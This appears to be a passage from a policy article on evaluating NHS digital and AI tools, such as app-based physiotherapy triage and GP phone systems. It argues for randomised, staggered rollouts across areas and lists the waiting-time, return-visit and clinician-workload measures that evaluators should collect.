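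Software can fail to bring measurable improvement even when its users are enthusiastic. NHS hospitals use OPTICA to plan when patients can go home, and NHS England's website claimed benefits for it. The Health Foundation found no measurable improvement in discharges among the trusts using it, according to a 2026 letter from the Office for Statistics Regulation, *Health Foundation analysis of the impact of the Optimised Patient Tracking*. Like waits for physiotherapy, hospital discharge depends on much more than software, including the availability of care home places.

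One neighbouring area could differ from the first by chance, so it is better to compare several. The evaluators can group the areas and randomly choose which group starts first, as in the trials that Alamoudi and colleagues recommend for judging safety. Every area eventually gets the service.

| | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | No app | App | App | App |
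| Group 2 | No app | No app | App | App |
| Group 3 | No app | No app | No app | App |

Between April and September, the evaluators can compare areas that have the app with areas that don't in the same season, and compare each area with its own past. If waits fall in each group soon after it starts, and not before, the app is very probably the reason. Drawing lots for the order matters because managers would otherwise tend to start with the keenest or best-staffed areas, which might have improved anyway. After the last group starts, the evaluators should keep collecting data for a full year, to cover a winter and catch late returns.

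A national service rarely opens everywhere on one day, so some area has to go last even if start dates aren't staggered to measure waiting times. That answers the usual objection, that staggering delays help for patients in the third group. The 200,000 or so patients due to get the NHS App tool first are in London, according to HTN. An average English practice has about 10,000 patients, so that is perhaps 20 practices, enough to draw lots for three or four starting dates. The areas buying Flok's planned clinics for hip, knee and pelvic problems could also start in turn, if they agree to. For phone queues, NHS England could compare a practice that has the tool with many that don't, using the new national data on GP practices' phone systems that amcunningham72's *Digital Triage in General Practice* describes.

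*AI might help the NHS*, a BMJ editorial, compares AI with medicines, for which the NHS expects evidence from randomised trials before widespread use. The comparison isn't perfect, because a queue is easier to reverse than a drug's side effects. Planning a randomised rollout also takes time, and people are in pain now, which is an argument for moving faster. But choosing the starting order by lot costs very little, and the government plans to spend £10 billion on NHS technology over three years.

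Whatever the design, the evaluators should count the same things in every area:

- the typical and longest times from a patient's first request to the first assessment, and to treatment, with app users and everyone else reported separately;
- how many people left the list each week, and whether they were treated, moved to the app or removed;
- returns to a GP, a physiotherapist or A&E with the same problem within six months of leaving the app;
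- total requests from all sources, compared with the same weeks in earlier years and with areas that don't have the app;
- clinicians' hours, including the time they spend reviewing the AI's work and helping patients to use it.

Shaw and colleagues warn that digital systems often deliver "false savings", where a gain in one place creates work in another. At the practice that cut its calls by 59%, the remaining calls became slightly longer because receptionists were helping some patients fill in the online form. If a tool saves receptionists 100 hours on the phone and adds 60 hours of reading summaries for GPs, the practice saves 40 hours overall, but patients may wait longer for a GP.
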